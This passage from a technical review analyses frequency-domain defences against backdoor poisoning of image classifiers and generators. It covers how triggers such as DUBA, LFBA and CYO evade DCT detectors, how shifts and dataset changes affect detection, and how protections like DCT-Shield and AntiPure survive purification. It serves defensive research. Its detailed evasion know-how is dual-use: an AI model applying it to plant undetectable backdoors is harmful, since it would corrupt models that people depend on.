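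At its default strength, DUBA succeeded at least 99% of the time on four datasets and three networks. Gao and colleagues also ran the 2021 DCT detector on DUBA and four other attacks, and report detection rates of 91.7% for BadNets, 96.4% for a blended picture, 69.0% for WaNet, 58.2% for FIBA and 49.96% for DUBA.

The DUBA paper takes the 49.96% figure as proof of evasion, but its meaning isn't clear without a false-positive rate. If it is the share of DUBA images that the detector flagged, the detector still found half of them. If it is the accuracy on a test set that was half clean, the detector did no better than chance. Either way, it would not have stopped the attack. In the running case, finding half the poisoned images would leave 250, and an attacker at inference would succeed about half the time.

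DUBA also uses a weaker trigger during training than at inference, so the detector might find even fewer of its training images.

### When the trigger and the picture share frequencies

These attacks suggest a general limit on filtering. If a trigger uses the same frequencies as the content the classifier needs, a filter that removes one also removes the other. The limit can be exact. Let C be the DCT coefficients of the picture, leaving out the average brightness, and Δ the trigger's change to them. Suppose that the squared change is the same fraction κ of the picture's energy at every frequency. If a filter deletes a set D of coefficients, then

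$$\Delta^2=\kappa\,C^2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{\sum_{D}\Delta^2}{\sum\Delta^2}=\frac{\sum_{D}C^2}{\sum C^2}$$

If a trigger's spectrum has the same shape as the picture's, a filter removes the same share of energy from both. To halve the trigger's strength, the filter would have to remove three quarters of its energy, and therefore three quarters of the picture's variation. A fixed trigger cannot match every picture this closely, but it can roughly match the average spectrum of clean pictures.

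The argument is weaker than the formula makes it look, because a frequency's importance to a classifier is not always proportional to its energy. A frequency can also affect the model strongly without being necessary for it. Adding a wave at that frequency can disrupt classification, even though the model can often classify images correctly without their original content there. CYO uses the most sensitive frequencies, yet in the FREAK tests JPEG stopped the attack and lowered clean accuracy by only 7.5 points.

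The accuracy figures for LFBA also overstate the cost of filtering, since Qiao and colleagues filtered only the test images.

The argument also applies only to defences that examine each image separately. A fixed additive trigger changes a coefficient by the same signed amount in every poisoned image, whereas natural variation between photographs largely cancels out in an average. In the running example, 500 of the 5,500 images labelled "bird" are poisoned. If a coefficient has standard deviation s among clean images, chance moves its average over 5,500 images by only about 0.013s. A trigger that adds 0.45s to the coefficient in each poisoned image would move the class average by three times as much, even though a single poisoned image would look normal.

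This calculation assumes the defender knows the clean average. Classes differ naturally, particularly at low frequencies, so the defender would need trusted images to estimate it. A trigger that varies between images would weaken the signal, and two poisoned images would barely move the average. SCR, a 2026 detector by Yang and colleagues, applies a related idea to the model's internal features.

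### Retraining, randomising and combining defences

Retraining the detector is the best-tested response. It considerably improved detection of smooth triggers but apparently also caused many more false alarms. It is unclear from the experiment whether the retrained detector still catches sharp triggers as well as before. FIBA and DUBA performed well against the 2021 detector, but a version retrained on low-frequency triggers might detect both attacks better.

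Randomising the filter would prevent the attacker from knowing which frequencies will survive. But if the defender divided the spectrum into ten bands and deleted five at random from each training image, a trigger confined to one band would survive in about 250 of the 500 poisoned images, and about 75 are enough for BadNets. At inference the trigger would survive half the time, and the attacker could try again. Every clean picture would also lose half its bands. Deleting more bands would stop more triggers but damage the pictures further, because triggers and image content would still share frequencies.

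*Lite-BD*, by Miah and Bi, tries each band in turn, so it doesn't have to guess the right one. This does little against triggers spread over many bands, such as BadNets.

**Combining defences** looks more promising, because different methods miss different attacks:

| Attack | ASR on CIFAR-10 without a defence | A defence that worked at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth trigger | 97–99.7% | *Lite-BD* reduced the ASR to 11% |
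| FTrojan | 99.1–100% | JPEG at quality 90 reduced the ASR to 9% |
| FIBA | 69–99% | FREAK detected 90% (on ImageNet) |
| LFBA | 99.9% | JPEG at quality 50 reduced the ASR to 76% |
| CYO, 1% poisoned | 99.4% | FREAK detected 99% (on ImageNet) |
| DUBA | 99–99.98% | the 2021 detector may have flagged half |

FREAK and the 2021 detector complement each other. FREAK caught 90% of FIBA images but only 9% of blended ones, while the 2021 detector caught 58% of FIBA images and about 96% of blended ones. Flagging an image when either detector does would catch most images from both attacks, but could also wrongly flag up to 8% of clean images at the published rates. These rates come from different datasets, however, and an attacker who knew about both detectors could design a trigger to pass both.

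Combining filters may also require the attacker to poison more images, but the effect depends on the dataset. Hammoud and Ghanem prepared CYO for both JPEG and an autoencoder and poisoned only 0.2% of the images. Without a filter, the attack's ASR was 3% on CIFAR-10, 32% on CIFAR-100 and 74% on traffic signs.

The newest results favour neither attacks nor defences. The trigger in *3S-Attack* (2025) and the coarser pattern in *Checkerboard* (2026) each got past a frequency defence, but SCR has a high average detection rate across attacks that include one with its trigger in the DCT coefficients. Methods that use more than the spectrum of a single image may therefore have an advantage, although SCR still needs to be tested against an attack designed to evade it.

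### What an adaptive test should include

In an adaptive test, the attacker needs to know the whole defence, including the transform, the filter, the decision rule and any retraining, and should search for the trigger that works best against it. The search should include low and middle frequencies and, if the filter is random, cover many possible filters. Moving a fixed pattern to one other frequency is too weak a test. Moving FTrojan's trigger to three low-frequency positions at the same strength gave success rates between 14% and 84% on CIFAR-10, but LFBA shows that a careful search can do much better.

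A fair evaluation also needs to let the defender retrain the detector on known triggers, then test it on a type of trigger that was absent from the retraining. This matters because the retrained detector in Zeng's experiment did well on one blurred pattern but missed the others.

The test should vary the trigger's strength and the number of poisoned images, from a handful to several per cent of the dataset, and allow a stronger trigger at inference than in training. It should measure training-set screening and inference separately. It should also report the detection rate with the false-positive rate, and the ASR after filtering with the clean accuracy of a model trained on filtered images, because neither the detection rate nor the ASR means much alone.

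Independent measurements also matter. The reported ASR of FIBA on CIFAR-10 ranges from 69% to 99%, so a defence may look effective only because the attack was weak. Qiao and colleagues report two results for FTrojan under BM3D that match those in the FTrojan paper to the second decimal place, even though they filtered the test images and the original experiment filtered the training images. They may have copied the numbers instead of repeating the experiment.

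## What happens when images or datasets shift

Two kinds of shift can affect a frequency defence. An image, or the trigger in it, can move by a few pixels, or a defender can train a detector on one kind of image and use it on another. A small movement changes individual DCT coefficients a great deal, but a change of dataset has harmed detection more in published tests.

### Moving the whole picture

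Suppose that every pixel moves by a positions in one direction and b in the other, and that pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. This is a circular shift. Substituting x′ = x − a and y′ = y − b in the DFT formula gives

$$F_{a,b}(u,v)=\frac1N\sum_{x,y}f(x-a,y-b)\,e^{-2\pi i(ux+vy)/N}=e^{-2\pi i(ua+vb)/N}\,\frac1N\sum_{x',y'}f(x',y')\,e^{-2\pi i(ux'+vy')/N}$$

The picture and the waves both repeat every N pixels, so the last sum covers the same N² positions as before and equals N times F(u,v). Therefore

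$$F_{a,b}(u,v)=e^{-2\pi i(ua+vb)/N}\,F(u,v),\qquad |F_{a,b}(u,v)|=|F(u,v)|$$

When an image shifts, only the phase of its Fourier coefficients changes, and it changes more at higher frequencies. *Optimal translational-rotational invariant dictionaries for images* (2019) gives the same rule and adds that rotating the image by a quarter-turn rotates the grid of coefficients by the same amount.

DCT coefficients behave differently. For example, a row of eight pixels with the values cos(π(2n+1)/8), where n runs from 0 to 7, is one full wave and exactly matches the DCT pattern with index 2. The table shows what happens when the row moves two pixels to the left, with wraparound.

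| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCT, original row | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DCT, moved row | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 |
| DFT magnitude, either row | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

The DCT coefficient that held all the energy drops to zero. In the DFT, the phase at index 1 moves from 22.5 to 112.5 degrees, but the magnitudes stay the same.

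The DCT differs because it treats the row as if its mirror image followed it. When the row moves left, its mirror image moves right, so the doubled row changes shape instead of just moving. *Unification of Signal Transform Theory* (2026) describes the DCT as the natural transform for shifts and reflections of the doubled row, not for shifts of the original row.

Even so, indices 1 and 3 hold 99% of the moved row's energy, and the upper four indices hold only 1%. The movement would hardly change the output of a detector that adds up energy over broad bands, but it might greatly change the output of one with a separate weight for each coefficient.

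Mirroring a picture changes its DCT coefficients less than moving it does, since mirroring only reverses the sign of coefficients with an odd index in the mirrored direction. *Fighting deepfakes by detecting GAN DCT anomalies* (2021), which uses DCT coefficients to recognise generated faces, reports extremely high accuracy on mirrored pictures.

### Moving only the trigger

The shift theorem might suggest that a detector using DFT magnitudes can ignore where the trigger is. This would be true if the trigger were the whole picture. But when a trigger moves inside a photograph that stays put, the two sets of waves combine differently. If X is a DFT coefficient of the clean picture and Δ that of the trigger's change, then moving the change by a and b pixels gives

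$$\big|X+e^{-i\theta}\Delta\big|^2=|X|^2+|\Delta|^2+2|X||\Delta|\cos(\varphi_X-\varphi_\Delta+\theta),\qquad \theta=\frac{2\pi(ua+vb)}{N}$$

The last part, the cross term, depends on the trigger's position. Suppose X has magnitude 5, Δ has magnitude 3, and their crests line up, so the total is 8. At the highest horizontal frequency, moving the trigger one pixel sideways puts the two waves in opposition, and the total falls to 2. If the trigger replaces the pixels beneath it, it covers different pixels after the move, so Δ changes too.

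The cross term between picture and trigger mostly cancels when power spectra are averaged over many pictures, because the pictures' phases differ. The average still rises by the trigger's own power, |Δ|², wherever the trigger is placed, so position matters less to a defender who compares whole classes than to one who judges each picture separately.

With the DCT, a trigger's position affects its own spectrum. When a plain 3-by-3 square is in the corner of a 32-by-32-pixel image, 83% of the energy it adds lies where both frequency indices are in the lowest third, and 0.8% where both are above it. If the square moves three pixels inwards in both directions, these shares become 64% and 3.9%. The difference arises because the DCT treats the image as if it were mirrored at its borders. This doubles the width of a corner square in each direction, and a wider pattern has lower frequencies. The corner,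 a common place for triggers in experiments, is therefore a good place to hide a plain square from a DCT detector.

Zeng and colleagues put the rectangles in their imitation poisons at random positions, which should help their detector cope with triggers in different places. FREAK, which compares sensitivity maps, is partly protected when the whole image shifts. Its maps depend on the difference between the phases of the image and of the network's response. If the response shifts with the image, both phases change equally and the map stays the same. A convolutional network's response shifts with the image only approximately.

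### Real crops

Moving a crop by four pixels horizontally and vertically replaces about 23% of a 32-by-32 picture with new content, because photographs do not wrap around at the edges. This changes DFT magnitudes as well as phases.

Filling the gap with black is worse for a frequency detector. A row of eight pixels that all have the value 100 has no variation. If the row moves by one pixel and a black pixel fills the gap, 28% of the resulting variation is in the upper four DCT indices. Image classifiers often train on pictures that software has moved and padded like this, so a defender should screen the pictures before this step. Otherwise the detector may learn to respond to black borders, or flag clean pictures because of them.

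### When moving the trigger breaks the backdoor

Moving a trigger slightly may weaken the attack more than it weakens detection. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained CIFAR-10 models on a 3-by-3 BadNets trigger in the bottom right corner. Moving the trigger by two or three pixels at inference cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%.

They turned this into a defence that transforms each picture before the model classifies it. On one of their two networks, flipping the picture horizontally lowered the ASR from 100% to 1.1% and clean accuracy from 91.9% to 91.0%. Flipping did not stop a clean-label attack, which still succeeded 95.7% of the time, perhaps because its trigger looked much the same after the flip. ShrinkPad lowered that attack's ASR to 3.7% but reduced clean accuracy by 3.8 percentage points.

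An attacker can prepare for image shifts by randomly transforming the poisoned training images, so that the network learns to respond to the trigger in many positions. According to Li, Zhai and colleagues, the attack then evades the defence. Ordinary training with random crops might have a similar effect by accident. A defender therefore can't rely on the trigger staying where it was in the training set.

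The trigger at inference may differ from the pattern used in training. In *Lilith* (2026), the attacker trains the model with one pattern and activates the backdoor with a family of others. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, these unseen patterns succeeded at least 90% of the time in all 25 combinations of dataset and network. Success rates fell more for most earlier attacks in the comparison, including some based on frequencies, when the pattern changed. A detector tuned on the poisons in a training set could therefore encounter quite different triggers at inference.

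The trigger can also be a spatial transformation of the whole image instead of an added pattern, as in *BATT* (2022). If the transformation were a circular shift, it would leave no trace in the DFT magnitudes. Other transformations would leave some traces, because software has to calculate new pixel values or fill in the edges, but harmless editing leaves the same kind of traces.

### Blocks that no longer line up

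Methods that cut a picture into blocks have an extra problem, because movement changes which pixels share a block. In the running example, the 3-by-3 square lies inside one of CLEANN's 4-by-4 patches. If it moved two pixels further in from both edges, it would touch four patches and alter 4, 2, 2 and 1 of their pixels. The evidence in each patch would usually be weaker, but four neighbouring marks might survive the step in which CLEANN discards isolated ones. Moving the square could therefore make detection harder or easier.

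Larger blocks split the trigger less often. If every position relative to the grid is equally likely, a 3-by-3 trigger fits inside one block 25% of the time with 4-by-4 blocks and 56% of the time with 8-by-8 blocks.

Clean pictures can also look different after a crop. JPEG compression may leave small jumps in brightness between its 8-by-8 blocks. Suppose that eight pixels with the value 100 come before eight with the value 110. On the original grid, each block is flat and has no variation. If someone crops four pixels from the start, the next block contains four pixels of each value:

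| Index | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCT coefficient, original blocks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DCT coefficient, block after the crop | −12.81 | 0 | 4.50 | 0 | −3.01 | 0 | 2.55 |

The upper four indices now hold 8% of the block's variation, although nobody has added anything to the picture. A detector trained only on pictures aligned with their JPEG blocks might mistake this for a trigger. Training it on randomly cropped clean pictures should help.

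Using the wrong block size can be as disruptive as moving the picture. In *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation*, Li, Zong and colleagues (2025) hide a message in half of a portrait's block-DCT coefficients so that an online image generator can tell if someone has altered the file. They simulated an attacker who knew which coefficients held the message and tried to round only the others. When the attacker used 8-by-8 blocks and the message used 16-by-16 blocks, 32% of the message's bits were wrong, compared with less than 0.1% normally. When the attacker used the right block size, the message stayed intact enough for the attack to pass the check.

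### What resizing and JPEG change

Li, Zong and colleagues also measured how many values change when someone resizes or compresses a portrait. They used 16-by-16 blocks.

| Treatment | DCT coefficients changed | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing by a factor of 4 | 97.1% | 77.9% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 95.9% | 84.5% |

They conclude that changes made in the frequency domain are more fragile than changes made to pixels. This is useful for a tamper alarm, which should respond to any alteration, but less informative about poison detectors. The percentages count every change, however small. Pixel values are whole numbers, so a change of less than half a level usually disappears when rounded, while a DCT coefficient can change by any amount. Altering one pixel also changes nearly all of the 256 coefficients in its block. The orthonormal DCT preserves energy, so the total squared change is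 the same in both domains, apart from rounding.

For a detector, it matters which frequencies change. Resizing mainly altered the higher frequencies, which the 2021 DCT detector checks for traces of a trigger, while GridPure, a purification method, mainly altered the low ones. An image sent through a website or messaging app may therefore have lost some of a trigger's high-frequency traces, or gained high-frequency traces that come only from processing.

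### Tests with triggers in different places

No published test appears to measure how often a frequency-based detector still finds a trigger that has been moved by a few pixels. The closest evidence comes from two related problems.

*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) studies triggers that become visible only when software shrinks the image. Many scaling methods read only some pixels, so an attacker can hide a trigger by changing just those. The altered pixels form a regular grid, which produces peaks in the DFT at positions the defender can calculate from the image's original and reduced sizes. One detector, peak spectrum, checks whether the signal at these positions is unusually strong compared with the rest of the spectrum.

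The triggers were a black box in the lower left corner, a black circle in the upper right, and a rainbow-coloured box in the lower left. Each row of the table shows the trigger used to calibrate the detector, and each column shows the trigger used to test it.

| Calibrated on | Accuracy on box | Accuracy on circle | Accuracy on rainbow box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 89.8% | 93.0% | 78.8% |
| Circle | 89.7% | 93.0% | 78.4% |
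| Rainbow box | 89.8% | 93.0% | 78.8% |

The choice of calibration trigger makes almost no difference. Quiring and colleagues explain that the peaks depend on the spacing of the altered pixels, not on the trigger's position. The calibration method probably helps too, since they set the threshold to flag 1% of clean images whatever the trigger.

Shrinking the circle made it about as hard to detect as the black box, so moving the trigger from one corner to the opposite one seems to have mattered little. But these triggers leave a grid that ordinary ones lack, so the result may not apply to a plain BadNets square. The detector also has to run on the image before it is shrunk. Compression weakens the peaks, and JPEG at quality 50 lowered accuracy on the black box to about 71%.

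*Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020), which inspired Zeng's detector, uses DCT coefficients to recognise pictures made by a GAN. One of its tests used pictures that had been randomly cropped and then enlarged to their original size. A network trained only on unaltered pictures was 83.5% accurate on these, while one trained on altered pictures reached 98.8%. This suggests that a DCT detector can learn to handle cropping if its training set includes cropped pictures. However, the test doesn't separate the effect of shifting the image content from that of enlarging it. The result also may not apply to small triggers, because they don't leave traces across the whole picture as a GAN does.

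### From photographs to traffic signs

Changing the dataset caused much larger errors. Zeng and colleagues trained detectors on CIFAR-10 photographs, on German traffic signs (GTSRB), or on both. They then tested each detector on pictures from another source, such as TSRD, a set of Chinese traffic signs. They also tried fine-tuning each detector on 100 clean pictures from the new source and 100 altered ones.

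Each cell in the next table gives the values before and after this tuning. The false-positive rates follow from the earlier rule for balanced test sets.

| Trained on | Tested on | False-positive rate | Detection of BadNets | Detection of Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | German signs | 63% → 17% | 99.6% → 96.0% | 96.2% → 45.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Chinese signs | 76% → 25% | 98.0% → 89.8% | 86.4% → 92.0% |
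| German signs | Chinese signs | 71% → 33% | 86.8% → 87.1% | 88.9% → 98.9% |
| Both | Chinese signs | 61% → 29% | 89.9% → 89.8% | 89.7% → 98.5% |

An untuned detector's high detection rate means little. The CIFAR-10 detector caught more BadNets images among the German signs than a detector trained on those signs did (99.6% against 92.6%), but only because it flagged most images, including clean ones. Suppose 1% of 50,000 German traffic-sign images carried the BadNets trigger. The untuned detector would flag about 498 poisoned images and 31,260 clean ones. After tuning, it would flag about 480 poisoned images and 8,450 clean ones, so roughly one flagged image in 19 would be poisoned.

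Tuning clearly helps, and 100 clean pictures are much easier to obtain than the tens of thousands needed to train the detector. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a defender can get satisfactory results by starting from a large public dataset. That seems too generous for a detector that still flags between a sixth and a third of clean pictures. (One of the German-sign results, for a natural picture used as a patch, implies 9% instead of 17%, which is probably an error or comes from a separate tuning run.)

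Training on similar subject matter did not make a detector transfer well. The detector trained on German traffic signs flagged 71% of clean Chinese ones, almost as many as the CIFAR-10 detector did. The camera, compression and any earlier resizing may affect an image's high frequencies more than its subject does. If so, a defender should choose clean images that went through the same processing as the suspect ones, not just images of the same things.

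The CIFAR-10 detector got worse at detecting Blend after tuning on German signs, missing more than half of the blended pictures. Zeng and colleagues blame the large difference between CIFAR-10 and the German signs, and say that the Chinese signs are closer to CIFAR-10. But the CIFAR-10 detector made more false alarms on the Chinese signs than on the German ones, which doesn't fit that explanation well. Tuning may instead have led the detector to classify hard outlines as normal, including those of the overlaid cartoon. This doesn't explain why tuning on Chinese signs improved detection of the same trigger. The result may also depend on which pictures were sampled, since there were only 100 altered pictures for five kinds of manipulation.

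Zeng and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on larger datasets transfer better. Before tuning, combining the two datasets lowered the false-positive rate on Chinese signs to 61%. After tuning, however, the detector trained on both datasets flagged 29% of clean pictures, compared with 25% for the one trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The combined detector was better at detecting Blend, so neither is clearly better overall.

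It is also unclear from the published numbers what goes wrong. The detector might still score poisoned pictures higher than clean ones, but with all scores higher than before. Raising the threshold would then fix most of the problem without retraining. If the two groups' scores overlap instead, no threshold would work. Reporting the detection rate at several false-positive rates would show which is happening. A defender who wanted few false alarms would still need more than 100 clean pictures to set a threshold, because a detector with a true false-positive rate of 1% has about a 37% chance of flagging none of 100 clean pictures.

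Detectors that examine models instead of images must also work on unfamiliar data. *ArcGen* (2025) trained such a detector on ten ImageNet classes that did not overlap with those of the models it checked. Its AUC was up to 14% higher than that of Meta Neural Analysis, the detector that ranked models with smooth triggers almost backwards. But both sets of classes came from ImageNet, so the shift was smaller than one from photographs to traffic signs.

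### Changing the size of the pictures

Image size affects both how well a detector works and whether it can run at all. Zeng's linear classifier worked well only on faces wider than about 160 pixels. Larger images have more high-frequency coefficients, but that may not be the only reason. A 3-by-3 patch has the same energy in an image of any size, and at 224 pixels it is spread over 49 times as many coefficients as at 32. The larger images probably also had larger triggers.

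Each of Zeng's detectors accepts only one picture size. The linear detector for faces, for example, takes 150,528 inputs, one for each colour value in a 224-by-224 picture. A defender therefore has to resize pictures of any other size, which alters the high frequencies the detector depends on.

Enlarging a 32-pixel picture to 224 pixels adds almost no new detail. The number of half-waves across the picture stays the same, so nearly all of the original content, including the trigger, ends up below index 32 out of 224. A detector trained on sharp 224-pixel photographs would rely on traces at much higher indices, where the enlarged picture contains mostly the effects of the enlargement.

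Shrinking can also hide a trigger by averaging it with the pixels around it. If software averages each 7-by-7 square of a 224-pixel picture into one pixel, a 3-by-3 patch 100 levels brighter than its surroundings raises one pixel of the small picture by about 18 levels, or several neighbouring pixels by less. If the model also works on the small picture, the detector's miss might not matter, because the backdoor may fail too. But if the defender shrinks pictures only for the detector, the trigger reaches the model at full strength.

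## Frequency defences and generative models

Researchers designed most frequency defences for classifiers, which label pictures. An image generator produces pictures, so its harmless outputs can look poisoned, and a filter can remove detail that the generator is supposed to learn. Some attacks also use triggers that aren't in a picture.

### Harmless generated pictures look suspicious

Generators leave high-frequency traces when they enlarge pictures, whatever the pictures are for. Zeng and colleagues' DCT detector caught every face with a smile added by a GAN, so it would probably also flag a face that a phone app had retouched with a similar network.

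Diffusion models can leave such traces too. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open model, first produces a grid of 64 by 64 positions, which a decoder enlarges to a picture 512 pixels wide. The traces depend on the decoder, so a detector that works on one generator's pictures may fail on another's.

Training sets collected from the web are likely to contain generated pictures. Suppose 500 of 50,000 pictures carry a BadNets trigger and another 2,500 are harmless pictures made by generators. If the detector flagged all the generated pictures and otherwise kept its CIFAR-10 rates, it would raise about 4,030 alarms, and about 450 of them (11%) would be correct. Without the generated pictures, 28% of alarms would be correct.

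If a defender added generated pictures to the detector's clean training examples, the detector would learn to ignore generator traces and might miss a trigger that a generator had added. Using the detector to screen a generator's own outputs would not help much either, because ordinary outputs and the attacker's chosen image pass through the same decoder.

*VagueGAN* (2025) describes an attack on image generators, but it adds little here because its evidence is a single image. One image can show that an attack is possible, but it is not enough to estimate a detection rate or a false-positive rate.

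### Filtering removes detail the generator should learn

A classifier can learn to recognise birds from blurred photographs. A generator trained on the same photographs learns to produce blurred birds. If a filter multiplies each frequency by M(u,v) and the generator learns the filtered pictures perfectly, the average energy of its outputs is

$$\overline{|F_{\text{out}}(u,v)|^2}=M(u,v)^2\;\overline{|F(u,v)|^2}$$

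After a Gaussian blur with σ = 1 pixel, a wave at half the highest frequency would appear in the generator's outputs at 29% of its normal strength. Sharpening the outputs could restore the wave by amplifying it about 3.4 times, but this would amplify whatever the generator had learned of the trigger by the same factor.

In the *Checkerboard* tests, deleting the 16-by-16 corner of highest-frequency DCT coefficients barely affected a CIFAR-10 classifier. The same filtering would remove those 256 coefficients per colour channel from a generator's training data. Their absence might be hard to notice in the generated images, but stronger filters would leave those images visibly soft.

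Removing suspicious pictures from the training set avoids the blur, but false alarms on finely textured pictures would leave the generator with fewer examples of fur, gravel and small print. It might then produce such textures less often or less well. A classifier may tolerate the loss if enough pictures of each class remain.

### Generators that train on encoded pictures

Latent diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, use an encoder to turn each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent. The diffusion model learns to remove noise from these latents, so a filter applied to the pixels affects it only through the encoder.

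A pattern can have a different frequency in the latent than in the image. Suppose someone adds a chequerboard with one-pixel squares to an even background. In Stable Diffusion, each latent position covers roughly 8 by 8 pixels, and the chequerboard looks the same in every block of that size. An encoder that treated all blocks alike would change every latent position by the same amount, so the highest frequency in the image would become the lowest in the latent.

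*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) measured the latent spectra of 50 pictures before and after poisoning. One poison raised the latents' high-frequency energy and two others lowered it, so a test for excess high frequencies would miss those two. JPEG compression of the pictures moved all three spectra closer to those of clean latents.

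The encoder can also turn a faint change in the pixels into a large change in the latent. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to disrupt Stable Diffusion by perturbing latents directly instead of through the encoder. The model trained on these latents mostly reproduced them, with little of the further distortion that pixel attacks cause. The researchers conclude that much of the strength of attacks on latent diffusion models comes from the encoder. The energy that a filter removes from the pixels therefore does not reliably indicate how much of the poison reaches the diffusion model.

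### JPEG against poisoned personalisation data

Textual inversion lets an image generator depict a new object after training on a few pictures of it. The training leaves the generator unchanged and learns only the numbers that represent one new word, which a user can then include in prompts. People who don't want their pictures used this way can add a faint perturbation to them that disrupts the training.

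Styborski and colleagues tested defences against six such poisons, which changed each pixel by at most about 16 brightness levels. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and CustomConcept101, a collection of picture sets for testing personalisation. They scored the generated pictures by their similarity to the clean originals, as measured by DINOv2, a network that compares image content, so higher scores are better.

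| Defence | Clean pictures | Poisoned pictures, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Regen (diffusion purifier) | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| PDMPure (diffusion purifier) | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| AdvClean (image filter) | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Noisier training steps only | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Mask around the object | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| JPEG and noisier steps | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| JPEG and mask | 0.46 | 0.45 |
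| All three (Safe-Zone Training) | 0.48 | 0.46 |

JPEG alone recovers about two thirds of the score lost to poisoning and does better than both diffusion purifiers. Against the three strongest poisons, it raises the score from 0.10 to between 0.33 and 0.36. Adding the mask, which makes training ignore errors outside the object, brings the average almost up to the score for clean images. Restricting the training steps as well adds only 0.01.

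Training only on noisier steps works because the poisons mainly affect steps with low or moderate noise. Added noise hides faint detail first, so this restriction resembles a low-pass filter, although it acts on the latent instead of the image. Used alone, the restriction helped against the three strongest poisons but lowered the score for the other three.

JPEG compression lowers the DINOv2 score on clean pictures by only 0.01, but this doesn't refute the argument about lost detail. Textual inversion doesn't retrain the generator, which can already produce sharp edges and textures. DINOv2 also mainly compares content, so its score may not reflect a slight loss of sharpness. The drop could be much larger for a generator trained from scratch on pictures compressed this heavily.

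Like unlearnable examples, these poisons don't install a backdoor, so the results don't show whether JPEG would stop a generator from learning a trigger. They also don't show how JPEG performs against a perturbation designed to survive it.

### DCT-Shield: protection built to survive JPEG

A filter that cleans a poisoned dataset can also remove protective perturbations from people's pictures, so better filters are not always welcome. Artists may add these perturbations to guard their style, and other users may add them because they worry about fake images. Someone who filters them out may want to train on the pictures or edit them without permission.

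Bala, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *DCT-Shield*, make a perturbation that is meant to stop diffusion models from editing a picture:

1. Convert the picture to JPEG's DCT coefficients, including the rounding step, at a chosen quality.
2. Change each rounded coefficient by up to one step, choosing the changes so that the generator's encoder produces a misleading latent.
3. Convert the coefficients back to a picture, which the owner can save in any format.

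The size of these changes explains why they can survive compression. Suppose that the original JPEG table uses steps of size s, so a full change moves a coefficient by s. If someone compresses the picture again with steps of size s′, rounding moves the original and protected values by at most s′/2 each. Ignoring pixel rounding, the difference D between them after compression satisfies

$$s-s'\;\le\;D\;\le\;s+s'$$

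At higher quality settings, s′ is smaller than s, so part of the change must remain. For the highest brightness frequency, common encoders use a step of about 30 at quality 85 and 10 at quality 95, so a change of 30 made for quality 85 would survive at quality 95. At quality 50 the step is 99, so a coefficient the owner had moved from 0 to 30 would return to 0.

Bala and colleagues tested JPEG at qualities from 65 to 95. A version that changes only brightness, designed for quality 85, kept its protection better than earlier methods across this range. But Styborski and colleagues used JPEG at quality 25, where the same quantisation step is about 198. A user willing to accept such heavy compression might still remove much of the protection.

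When images aren't compressed, DCT-Shield's main advantage is that its changes are harder for people to see. Human raters scored the appearance of 150 protected pictures at 4.22, compared with 3.96 for PhotoGuard, the best-rated earlier method. The two prevented edits about equally well. Edits of the protected pictures differed from edits of the originals by 0.684 for DCT-Shield and 0.679 for PhotoGuard on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference between images.

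DCT-Shield also remained more effective than the earlier methods on most measures when Bala and colleagues cropped and resized the pictures or used AdvClean. These tests don't establish that it would work against a diffusion purifier, which replaces fine detail instead of rounding coefficients.

### AntiPure: protection aimed at the purifier

Yang and colleagues (not the group behind SCR) designed AntiPure for images that someone purifies before using them to train a generator. They found it hard to preserve an ordinary protective perturbation through a diffusion purifier, because the purifier's random changes are larger than the perturbation. AntiPure therefore attacks the purifier, making it leave artefacts for the generator to learn.

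The purifier works directly on pixels, so it has no encoder to exploit. It also keeps the picture's overall structure, which limits the attack mainly to fine detail. AntiPure searches for a faint perturbation that increases the high-frequency DCT coefficients in small patches of the purifier's estimate of the clean picture. The perturbation also makes the purifier respond similarly at different noise levels, so its denoising is less suited to each level.

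Yang and colleagues compared AntiPure with Anti-DreamBooth, an earlier protection, on celebrity faces. They purified the protected pictures and then used DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a generator on a few pictures of one subject. The table gives the similarity between generated and real faces, followed by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones. The pictures' owner wants low similarity and a high FID.

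| Purification iterations | Anti-DreamBooth | AntiPure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.602 / 124.6 | 0.636 / 54.5 |
| 20 | 0.635 / 84.8 | 0.627 / 60.0 |
| 30 | 0.647 / 81.2 | 0.608 / 68.8 |
| 40 | 0.639 / 77.3 | 0.599 / 78.2 |

More purification weakens Anti-DreamBooth but appears to strengthen AntiPure. After ten iterations of purification, Anti-DreamBooth is still better on both measures, so it is the better choice for an owner who expects light purification. After 40 iterations, AntiPure is clearly better only in face similarity.

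The table has no result for unprotected pictures after purification, which is an important control. Purification damages pictures too, so some of AntiPure's apparent success at 40 iterations may come from the purifier alone. Without purification, unprotected pictures gave a similarity of 0.694 and an FID of 37.4.

AntiPure also needs full access to the purifier during the search, and Yang and colleagues leave better transfer to unknown purifiers for future work. AntiPure relies on high frequencies, so JPEG compression is an obvious countermeasure, and Yang and colleagues suggest that compression weakened their results on one of their two face datasets. Someone who applied both heavy JPEG compression and a diffusion purifier might defeat both AntiPure and DCT-Shield, though with a greater loss of picture quality.

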